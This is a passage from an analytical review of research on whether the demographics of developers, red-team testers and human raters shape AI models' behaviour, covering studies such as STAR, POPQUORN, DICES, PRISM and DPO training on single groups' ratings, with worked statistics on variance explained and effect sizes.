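The result fits the workforce argument, but a comparison of only 13 pairs with 14 would reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation. The researchers also collected data on gender, race, disability and other traits, and chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation after the sessions because it split them almost evenly. Sexual orientation couldn't be randomly assigned, so LGBTQ students may also have differed from the others in their politics or their interest in discrimination. It's unclear whether they changed their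 partners' minds or just added their own opinion to the joint decision. A "mistake" meant departing from labels that researchers had given the features in advance, so the study measured agreement with those labels.

Professionals report similar benefits. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people from four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees credited diverse teams with spotting bias, bringing empathy to the work and making decisions more inclusive. Interviews can show how people think diversity helps, for instance by bringing in someone who questions an assumption. But the researchers did not compare these teams' software with that of less diverse teams, and people who value diversity may credit it with successes that had other causes.

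*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), another study of practitioners, lists a homogeneous team and a failure to consider the diversity of users as separate warning signs of bias. The distinction matters in practice because any team, homogeneous or mixed, can study its users or neglect to.

### Gender and outlook

People often use demographics as a stand-in for how developers think. *'It wasn't me'* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) measured both in an online experiment with 263 programmers in the United States, about 75% of them men.

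Each programmer read one of two short texts. In one, leading experts agreed that programmers should concentrate on technical work and leave bias to others. In the other, the experts agreed that programmers share responsibility for bias. The programmers then rated statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups" from 1 to 7. They also completed a questionnaire on whether society should try to make groups more equal, and the researchers used their answers to divide them into a more egalitarian and a less egalitarian half.

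| Average intention to correct bias (1 to 7) | Told it is not their responsibility | Told it is |
|---|---|---|
| Less egalitarian programmers | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| More egalitarian programmers | 5.61 | 5.70 |

Outlook made a large difference. When told that bias was somebody else's job, the more egalitarian half scored 1.9 points higher than the less egalitarian half. The text on shared responsibility narrowed that gap to about 0.7 points, almost entirely by raising the less egalitarian half's scores.

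Women supported equality more than men did, averaging 2.00 on the questionnaire against men's 3.19, where higher scores mean less support. Despite this substantial gap, a randomly chosen man would be more egalitarian than a randomly chosen woman about 30% of the time if scores in each group follow a bell curve. Raising women's share of the group from 22% to 50% would lower its average score by about 0.3 points. An employer who wanted egalitarian programmers could therefore make some progress by hiring more women, but would learn much more by asking candidates what they think. Gender did not significantly change how programmers responded to the two texts.

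These are intentions, which may not predict what people do under a deadline. The texts also made it fairly obvious which answers the researchers expected, so some participants may have given those answers to please them. Cowgill and colleagues examined actual code and found that reminding programmers about bias did little to reduce it. Together, the two studies suggest that it is easier to make programmers want to correct bias than to get them to succeed.

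### Models from different countries and companies

Models from different places express different positions, as one would expect if developers' outlooks affect their models. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared how favourably 19 models of that year described 3,991 political figures. They asked each model to describe a figure, without hinting that they were interested in opinions. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked how favourable the writer seemed to be towards the figure. They repeated this in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported.

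US models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models answering in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini rated figures associated with inclusion and sustainability more highly than xAI's Grok did, while Grok was relatively favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini.

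"Creators" in the paper's title means companies and the regions they come from. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what caused the differences, since most developers publish too little about how they build their models. Besides the developers' own backgrounds, the possible causes include:

- the language of the question, and what people have written in that language
- the developer's choice of training text
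- the law (China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require services to uphold "core socialist values")
- company policy, including which customers a company hopes to attract
- the raters, and the instructions they follow

The comparisons in the study differ in how many of these causes they can exclude.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
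| One model in two languages | Company, developers | Language, text available in it, raters for each language |
| Gemini and Grok, both in English | Language, country | Company policy, choice of text, developers, raters |
| Chinese models in Chinese and US models in English | Very little | Any of the causes above |

Comparing one model's answers in two languages is the most useful way to examine whether developers' backgrounds matter, because the same people built the model whichever language it answers in. The model's positions still shifted with the language. The scale that best separated the answers ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, and answers in English, French and Spanish were nearer the progressive end. Much of what looks like a national outlook may therefore come from the text a model was trained on.

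Language cannot explain the gap between Gemini and Grok. Deliberate policy seems a likelier explanation than developers' backgrounds, because Google and xAI hire from much the same pool of engineers, and it is hard to think of a demographic trait that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI share and that Google and Meta lack. One of the outliers in the study was Teuken, a model whose European developers set out to reflect European values. Buyl and colleagues suggest that, among Chinese developers, Baidu was catering to its home market, while Alibaba may have wanted to do well on international rankings.

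Another weakness is that each model rated its own descriptions, so two models could write equally warm descriptions and still rate their warmth differently. Even without that problem, comparing finished products can't isolate the effect of demographics. A better test would be for one company to give two demographically different teams the same brief and resources, then compare the models they produce.

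### Testing as a search for faults

The case for diversity is different when people are looking for faults, because nobody averages their findings. If even one person finds a fault, the developers can fix it.

Suppose a model repeats an insult that only people from Manila recognize. If they make up 2% of the people a company recruits testers from, a random team of ten has an 18% chance of including at least one. If the company raises their share to 10%, the chance rises to 65%. Raising their share of a pool of raters from 2% to 10% would change the overall average rating by only 0.016 if their average differed from the other raters' by 0.2.

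Testers also catch more faults together when they make different mistakes. If two testers each miss a fault half of the time and their misses are independent, both miss it 25% of the time. If their misses correlate at 0.8, both miss it 45% of the time, so the second tester adds little.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed test of whether testers' demographics matter. It had 225 people in the United States deliberately try to make a Google model break its safety rules, a practice known as red teaming. The researchers asked some testers to get the model to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as Black women. Members of that group carried out half of these attacks and outsiders the other half. Other participants, the annotators, then judged whether the model had broken the rule. The annotators usually belonged to the targeted group,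 but the researchers deliberately used outsiders for some conversations.

| Outcome | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators saw hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Annotators saw stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Annotators saw a violation, both rules combined | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Testers got the model to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
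| Testers got the model to break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

(By convention, a difference is statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The published figures for outsiders are not entirely consistent. The main text gives 30% for both rules combined, while the detailed results give 38% or 39%.)

Belonging to the targeted group affected how people judged the model's responses, mainly for hate speech, but made no significant difference to how often testers managed to provoke the model. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, such as praise for a group's supposed talents, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

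Even for judging, the effect on a whole pool would be small. If group members' share of the annotators rose from 10% to 50%, a gap of six percentage points would add about 2.4 violations per 100 conversations. Part of the gap may also come from the instructions. Matched annotators read that members of a group are best placed to judge harm to it because of their lived experience, which could have encouraged them to find more violations. A higher count is also not necessarily more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets should have priority in deciding whether it is hateful, a moral position that many people would accept.

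The result for testers doesn't settle the main argument for diversity. Members and outsiders could succeed equally often but find different faults, in which case a mixed team would find more than either group alone. To check this, researchers would have to count the distinct faults each group found, not just how often each succeeded.

What testers look for also depends heavily on what they are told to do. Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of their testers' conversations with those from two earlier projects that had given testers more freedom. About 42% of the conversations in their project fell into two clusters on gender and racial bias, compared with 6% in an Anthropic project and 3% in a public contest at the hacking conference DEF CON. The projects differed in other ways, including the models and the testers, but a gap that large is probably due mostly to the instructions. A company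 worried about racism in its model can ask its existing testers to look for it, as well as recruit new testers.

Some faults may still be hard for outsiders to recognize. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, worked with 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many Koreans regard as less capable than graduates of universities in Seoul. Because university places are supposed to reward merit, an outsider might take this prejudice for a fair assessment. Participants drew on their own experiences of discrimination to design attacks on the models. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also a sense of agency from protecting others. The researchers had screened out seven applicants with signs of trauma, so the strain could be worse without this screening.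 All the testers came from the stereotyped group, so the study can't show how many faults outsiders would have missed.

Occupation may matter as much as demographics, since a group of computer scientists balanced by gender and ethnicity could still have nobody who recognizes a dangerous drug dose. Kim and colleagues mention earlier work in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. Yet in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), none of the 22 participants reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming.

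Some developers may hope to simulate the missing people. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes a system that writes attacks in the voice of invented characters, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother. The characters made the attacks more varied but fell far short of real experience, and some were stereotypes. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a later paper on the approach, recommends that for high-stakes uses, someone from the community a character represents review the character and ideally help write it.

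## How much of raters' disagreement demographics explain

People who rate the same text often disagree. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) asked 262 Americans how offensive they found a set of Reddit comments. Their agreement was 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Recruiting a different mix of people will change the ratings if this disagreement follows demographic lines, but will change little if it mostly reflects individual taste.

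### What a rating consists of

Suppose a woman gives a comment 4 out of 5 for offensiveness. A statistician could split her rating into five parts:

- 2.0, the average over all comments and raters
- +1.2 for the item, because most people find this comment worse than the others
- +0.1 for the group, because women rate comments slightly above the overall average
- +0.5 for the individual, because she is stricter than most women
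- +0.2 for chance, such as her mood or a slip of the mouse

The part labelled chance also includes any systematic effect that the statistician left out. If women object more than men to one comment but not to others, that difference is counted as chance unless the analysis has a separate term for it.

The variance explained by a factor is its share of all the differences between ratings. Take two groups of equal size whose average ratings differ by d standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary within each group. Each group's average lies d/2 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is d²/4. The variance within them is 1 in these units. The group's share of the total is therefore

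(d²/4) / (1 + d²/4) = d² / (d² + 4)

| Gap between two equal groups (d) | Variance explained | Chance that a random member of the higher group gives the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 71% |

(The last column assumes that ratings in each group follow a bell curve.)

The share is even lower when one group is small. If the gap is 0.5 and one group makes up a tenth of the pool, group membership explains about 2% of the variance.

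A difference between groups can be statistically significant yet explain almost none of the variance, because significance also depends on sample size. With about 1,600 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, which explains only 0.25% of the variance.

### Two answers from one dataset

Pei and Jurgens collected their ratings for POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 judgements by 1,484 people whose sex, age and race matched those of the US population. In the part on offensiveness, each person rated 50 of 1,500 comments on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers favoured borderline comments, where they expected people's backgrounds to matter most.

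Scores differed significantly by race and age. Black raters scored the same comment about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored it 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Scores did not differ significantly between men and women or by level of education.

Their analysis accounted for some comments being worse than others, but not for some raters being stricter. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated the analysis in *Who and What?* with an extra term for each rater, and every significant demographic difference disappeared.

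| Comparison | Difference without rater terms (standard error) | Difference with rater terms (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian raters | 0.18 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.16) |
| Hispanic and Asian raters | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |
| White and Asian raters | −0.11 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.13) |
| Non-binary people and men | −0.23 (0.06) | −0.23 (0.21) |

The estimated gaps barely changed, but their uncertainty grew about three and a half times. A strict rater's 50 ratings will all be high, so they are closer to one piece of evidence about that rater's group than to 50. The original analysis treated them as 50, which made its estimates look more certain than they were. Maurer and colleagues' version is the better guide to what would happen with new raters, because the sample for comparing groups is the 262 people, not their 13,036 ratings.

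The increase also gives a rough estimate of how much individuals differ. If each person gives m ratings, and stable differences between people account for a share ρ of the variation left after allowing for the comments, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With m = 50, a ρ of about 0.24 matches the growth in the table. That would mean nearly a quarter of the disagreement about a given comment comes from some people being consistently stricter than others.

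The POPQUORN data don't show that the groups agree. With rater terms included, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black and Asian raters runs from −0.13 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with both no gap and a gap of half a point. If the sample matched the population, only about 35 of the 262 raters were Black, which is too few to establish whether the two groups differ, however many comments each person rates.

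In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues examined raters' characteristics, the wording of the texts and combinations of the two in POPQUORN and three other datasets of ratings of harmful language. No rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself in POPQUORN or in Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset with 1,385 raters after cleaning. Most of the clear effects came from features of the texts, such as the number of hateful or negative words. The method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, which is sensible with hundreds of candidate effects, but it could easily have missed a modest gap between groups.

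### Knowing the group and knowing the person

Another way to measure how much demographics matter is to test whether they help predict an individual's ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using toxicity ratings of 22,360 online comments by 5,002 people. They trained a model with a separate component for each rater, then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a check, they also assigned people to random groups of the same sizes.

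Using the real groups didn't improve predictions. On a 0-to-100 measure of accuracy, predictions for men scored 68.0 without group components, 67.7 with the real groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women, the corresponding scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group's average is true of each member. White raters may on average be more likely to call African American English toxic, but a developer can't infer from this whether a particular White rater will.

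The model had already learned from each person's own ratings, so it may have picked up whatever their age or gender would have added. A harder test is to predict ratings by people whose ratings were not used in training. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues ran this test in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. The ratings covered the offensiveness of comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations, and how intimate or positive tweets were. They trained Llama 3, one of Meta's open models, to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text and the rater's gender, age, race and education, or from the text and an identification number for the rater.

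For raters whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and each rater's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. For new raters, demographics hardly helped. The earlier improvement had come mainly from raters whose demographic profile was unusual enough to identify them individually, as the number did, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree.

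These results are compatible with small gaps between groups. Suppose 70% of men and 64% of women consider a comment inoffensive. The best guess for anyone, man or woman, is "inoffensive", so knowing a rater's gender doesn't change the prediction. The experiments do show that a short demographic profile reveals little about how a person will rate. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Deng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from eight datasets in 2023. Age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the differences between raters.

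### Small differences in large pools

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct estimates of how much of the variance demographics explain. They split each judgement in three datasets into a baseline for the text, a shift due to the rater's demographics and a remainder.

The three datasets were POPQUORN, DICES and D3CODE. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built DICES (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) to study disagreement about whether chatbot conversations are safe. It has an unusually large number of ratings per conversation. In one part, 104 people gave 36,050 ratings of 350 conversations, so nearly every rater judged nearly every conversation. This makes groups easier to compare, because differences between them can't come from one group having seen worse conversations. In *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues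 asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found online comments.

| Dataset | Most variance explained by any one attribute | Equivalent gap between two equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1.7% | 0.26 standard deviations |
| POPQUORN | 2.6% | 0.33 |
| D3CODE | 6.2% | 0.51 |

The percentages refer to disagreement about the same text, and the last column was calculated by applying the formula above in reverse. Several attributes together could explain more of this disagreement. But two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

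These percentages understate how much demographics matter to a developer who averages many ratings. Averaging tends to cancel out individual quirks, but not a difference shared by a whole group. Suppose 40% of people in general find a post offensive, compared with 50% of one group. Using the general figure to predict one group member's answer gives an expected squared error of 0.26. Using the group's own figure lowers this to 0.25, an improvement of 4%. When predicting the share of 80 group members who will find the post offensive, the same switch lowers the error from 0.013 to 0.003, or by about three-quarters.

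Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they prompted language models to reason about each rater's demographics. Accuracy in predicting individuals' judgements stayed at about 59%, while the error in predicting a whole population's judgement fell by a third. Some of the improvement had little to do with which groups the raters belonged to. Without demographic information, the models predicted near-unanimous tolerance for 37% of the texts, compared with a true figure of 17%. Mentioning the rater's background lowered the prediction to 26%, apparently because it led the models to account for differences between people.

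A reward model trained on many thousands of comparisons predicts something closer to raters' average judgment than to any individual's. In a large pool, the effect of changing the demographic mix therefore depends on the gap between the groups' average judgments, and the share of variance that demographics explain is a poor guide to it.

### Where the differences concentrate

An average over thousands of comments can hide large differences in how groups rate some of them. In the STAR red-teaming experiment, members of the targeted group saw hate speech nine percentage points more often than outsiders. Orlikowski and colleagues cite similar findings by Goyal and colleagues, including that LGBTQ raters tended to judge homophobic content as more toxic. These gaps are large enough to matter to a developer, but with equal numbers of members and outsiders, the gap in STAR would explain less than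 1% of the variance in judgements.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues compared demographics with beliefs as explanations for raters' disagreement. They chose 15 short posts and asked 641 Americans to rate them. Five were hostile to Black people but contained no swearing, five were harmless but in African American English, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. Participants then answered questions about themselves, including whether they thought racial inequality was real and hate speech did harm.

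The table shows what predicted how offensive people found the anti-Black posts. For a correlation r, the variance explained is r².

| Characteristic of the rater | Association with higher ratings | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Empathy | r = 0.29 | 8% |
| Gender (women higher) | d = 0.32 | 2.5% |
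| Race (Black raters higher than White) | d = 0.30 | about 1% |

The gap between Black and White raters was similar in size to the gap between women and men, but it explains less of the disagreement because only 13% of the participants were Black. Black and White raters both found the posts highly offensive, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

Several things inflate the figures for beliefs. Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over five posts, which removes some of the chance variation in a single rating. The beliefs also overlap, so their percentages can't be added together. Asking whether someone believes racism is a problem is close to asking whether they will object to a post that belittles the problem. Some participants may also have adjusted their later answers to fit the ratings they had just given. But a smaller follow-up with 571 posts and 173 raters, which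 did include a term for each rater, again found that people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive.

Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but the posts with swearing as more offensive. Belief in traditional values explained about 6% of the variance in ratings of the posts with swearing. The researchers had expected Black and White raters to differ in their ratings of African American English, but found no significant difference.

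The previous section described a similar result for programmers, whose outlook on equality predicted their intentions much better than their gender did. A pool balanced by race and gender can still lean heavily to one side on the beliefs that affect the ratings. Sap and colleagues recruited for political diversity, but 59% of their participants were liberal and 29% conservative.

Combinations of attributes may matter when single ones do not. In Measuring Hate Speech, Maurer and colleagues found no clear effect of age or political ideology alone, but they did find an effect of the two combined. Older people gave lower ratings than younger people among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. These opposite differences would nearly cancel out in an analysis of age alone. Age also interacted with wording in POPQUORN, where hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger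 people's.

Findings of this kind need caution, because with so many possible combinations, some will stand out by chance. In one example from Maurer and colleagues, Hindu raters seemed to react differently to texts with slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters, but the texts with the most such material had happened to go to more Hindu raters, who mostly judged them not hateful. When the researchers split D3CODE's raters into two similar halves and analysed each separately, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

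Differences between countries may be larger than differences within one. D3CODE had the highest ceiling in Wang and colleagues' comparison, at 6.2%, although this is the maximum over region, country, age, gender and socio-economic status. A country's history can affect how its people read a particular text. Wang and colleagues describe a post on a subject with painful associations in Japan. Most raters did not find it offensive, but a Japanese rater did, even though Japanese raters were generally less likely than others to take offence. A developer relying on that general tendency would have wrongly expected the Japanese rater to be lenient about this post.

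Davani and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement comes from people's moral values and the norms of their society. Maurer and colleagues' analysis of the same data gives some support to the claim about moral values. The only rater characteristic with a clear effect by itself in both halves was how much importance raters placed on protecting people from harm. In another dataset, the clearest predictors were people's views on the specific comment, such as whether it should be taken down. Those views predict the rating well because they are almost the same judgement as the rating, so they are of little use for deciding whom to recruit.

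### From harmful text to chatbot answers

In most of this research, people score one text at a time, whereas preference data record a choice between answers. A rater or group that marks every answer down by half a point still prefers the same one. The demographic mix of raters can therefore change preference data only if groups differ in how they judge one answer relative to another. This makes the average gaps in POPQUORN less relevant to preference data than the finding that liberals and conservatives object to different kinds of post.

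Kirk and colleagues released the PRISM dataset in 2024 to record what different people prefer in conversations with chatbots. In it, 1,500 people made 27,172 comparisons of answers from 21 language models, with a median of 19 comparisons per person. Only 1% of the comparisons were in a language other than English. The participants wrote their own questions, and the project encouraged topics on which values differ. This makes the conversations more natural, but it complicates any comparison of groups, because only one person judged the answers to each question. If older participants preferred more cautious answers, this might be because they were more cautious or because they had asked about riskier subjects.

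*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* avoided this problem by showing many people the same answers. Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed about 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as requests for help with writing or travel plans, and chose one of four answers for each in their own language.

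The researchers had selected three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. Most sets varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from religious and traditional values to secular and rational ones. To someone grieving, one answer might offer the comfort of faith while another says that healing takes time. The other dimension runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

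Zhang and colleagues scored each person on both dimensions, from 0 if they always chose the traditional or survival answer to 1 if they always chose its opposite. In every country most people were near the middle, with a substantial minority in each direction. Surprisingly, the two dimensions did not account for significant variation between countries, even though researchers originally derived them from an international survey of values. Knowing whether a rater was Brazilian or French would therefore have been little help in predicting which of these answers they preferred, although nationality might matter more for requests about politics or religion than for travel plans.

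Some of the variation within countries is probably noise. With 20 requests per person, each score is based on only about seven choices. If everyone picked at random among the three answers, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, and roughly a third of people would score below 0.35 or above 0.65. The survey shows that people choose different answers, but it is weaker evidence of how many have consistent preferences.

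The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above each dimension's lowest model score. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

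This uniformity affects preference data because raters can choose only among the answers they see. Developers usually generate those answers by running one or more models several times. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. A religious rater and a secular rater who both see four secular answers may well pick the same one, perhaps because it is better written, and would then appear in the data to agree.

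To see how much this matters for training, the researchers had a model judge answers to the questions from PRISM. They told it to always choose the answer that better expressed a particular value, for example the more traditional answer. This is like replacing the whole pool of raters with people who share one preference. They then trained Llama models on the judge's choices and measured how often the trained model's answers expressed the value better than the original model's.

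Models fine-tuned on PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 different models, did better than the originals in close to 50% of comparisons, the rate expected by chance. Even when all the raters agreed, the model could not learn a preference that the answers rarely expressed. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and models fine-tuned on the new answers did better than the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the exact percentages may not match human judgments, but the difference between the two sets of answers is large.

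Zhang and colleagues used this method to generate most of the answers for Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same choice, which PRISM does not allow. People will probably disagree more than in ordinary preference data because the answers were deliberately made to differ more.

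## What happens when models are trained on different groups of raters

Researchers can directly test whether disagreement between groups of raters carries over into a finished model by training copies of one model on different groups' ratings and comparing the copies. They first did this with classifiers, programs that sort comments into acceptable and unacceptable, and later with language models.

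### Early tests with classifiers

*Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) describes two sets of classifiers, one trained on comments that men had labeled for toxicity and the other on comments that women had labeled. On average, women rated the comments slightly less toxic than men did. The table shows the share of toxic comments each set of classifiers caught, measured against men's labels and against women's.

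| Whose labels counted as correct | Classifiers trained on men's labels | Classifiers trained on women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 46% | 47% |
| Women's | 42% | 43% |

The result changed by one percentage point depending on who trained the classifier, and by four depending on who judged it. The two kinds of classifier also relied on many of the same words.

Gender may have been the wrong way to divide raters for those comments. Goyal (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, divided raters into pools by self-described identity and had each pool rate the same comments, many of which mentioned the raters' own groups. Raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they rated the comments about identity.

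In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) compared more groups. They showed people two versions of a comment that referred to different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. They trained a separate classifier on the answers of each gender, race, age group and political affiliation. The classifier trained on a group was not consistently the best at predicting that group's answers. The classifier trained on White raters predicted non-White raters' answers better than the one trained on non-White raters did (58.4% accuracy against 55.6%, where guessing gives 50%). The classifier trained on people under 38 also predicted older people's answers better than the one trained on older people did.

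This may be partly because the classifiers learned from people's guesses about what the average American would say, since Lerner and colleagues had too few personal opinions to train on. Those guesses probably differ less than personal opinions do. The groups also supplied unequal amounts of data, with roughly 1,600 White raters and 1,000 others.

Combining the nine group classifiers by vote was significantly more accurate for eight of the nine groups than using a single classifier trained on everyone's labels, typically by about four percentage points. The researchers suggest that voting reduced the influence of groups that had supplied more labels. But they compared the vote with a single classifier, and combining several classifiers usually improves accuracy even when each is trained on a random share of the data.

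### Language models trained on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind with language models. The researchers recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, to rate answers to questions about gender. Many of the questions were hostile, and the answers came from an open model without safety filtering. The researchers told the model to write some answers as an empathetic person and others as someone who believes in patriarchy.

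Each participant rated five answers, drawn at random from 1,761, on five-point scales. The scales covered toxicity, emotional awareness (whether the answer recognized and considered the user's feelings) and three other qualities. This produced 5,475 ratings of each quality.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers "18% less toxic" than women did. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, which means that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, not that their ratings were 18% lower. The last column of the table converts the main odds ratios into percentages, using hypothetical starting points of 30% and 50%.

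| Raters compared | Quality | Odds ratio | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 26% of men call an answer toxic when 30% of women do |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% of conservatives call it aware when 50% of liberals do |
| Black and White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% of Black raters call it aware when 50% of White raters do |

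These odds ratios correspond, by a standard conversion, to gaps of about 0.11, 0.13 and 0.20 standard deviations, so each would explain at most 1% of the variance. Politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings, and Americans and Germans did not rate any of the five qualities significantly differently.

The researchers then used DPO to train copies of seven open models, each copy on a single group's ratings. The models had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not.

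Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' raised it by 0.046. Each of these two increases amounts to between four and five extra emotionally aware answers in every hundred. Each effect appeared only in the quality the raters had judged, so training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, did not change emotional awareness.

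These three effects are less secure than their p-values, between 0.001 and 0.010, suggest. All seven models learned from the same ratings, so their agreement shows that the result does not depend on one particular model, but not that a new sample of raters would produce it. The sample included only 138 Black participants, who could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Because people rated different answers, only about a third of the answers in the Black raters' training set would be expected to appear in an equally large set from White raters. Some of the difference between the models could therefore come from the answers themselves or from a few unusual raters. Training on random groups of the same size would show how large a difference chance alone produces.

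### Composition beside the experiment's other choices

Ali and colleagues also varied how they collected, combined and used the ratings, so readers can compare the effects of those choices with the effect of who the raters were. One of those choices was the training method. One method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write several answers to the same request and favours those that score above the average for that set of answers.

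| Choice | Quality measured | Difference between the resulting models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Training for low toxicity alone, or for emotional awareness too | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 0.203 |
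| White or Black raters' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| DPO or GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

For toxicity, the raters' gender had the smallest effect in the table. The choice of scale mattered about as much, and majority voting more than twice as much. (The two-point version left out all neutral ratings, so part of its disadvantage may come from having less data.)

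The makeup of the rater group seems to matter more for emotional awareness than for toxicity. Training on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083 over the untrained models, and the gap between models trained on liberals' ratings and those trained on conservatives' ratings was more than half that size. For toxicity, training on everyone's ratings gave an improvement of 0.242, and the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings was about a seventh of that.

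Each demographic comparison also replaces the entire pool of raters, which is the largest change possible. If the effect is proportional to a group's share, raising women's share of the raters from 30% to 50% would lower toxicity by 0.2 × 0.035, or 0.007. Without recruiting anyone, a developer could lower it by twelve times as much by keeping every rating instead of using majority votes.

Comparisons of existing reward models also suggest that technical choices matter more. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) measured how closely reward models matched the opinions of different demographic groups. The match depended mainly on the reward model and less on the group, although the models consistently favoured some groups' opinions over others'.

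### Generous raters and strict raters

In all three of Ali and colleagues' demographic comparisons, models scored worse when trained on ratings from the group that rated the answers more favourably. Men saw less toxicity than women did, and models trained on men's ratings were more toxic. Black and conservative raters saw more emotional awareness than White and liberal raters did, respectively, but models trained on their ratings showed less of it. The models may have learned each group's standards. Alternatively, favourable ratings may carry less information.

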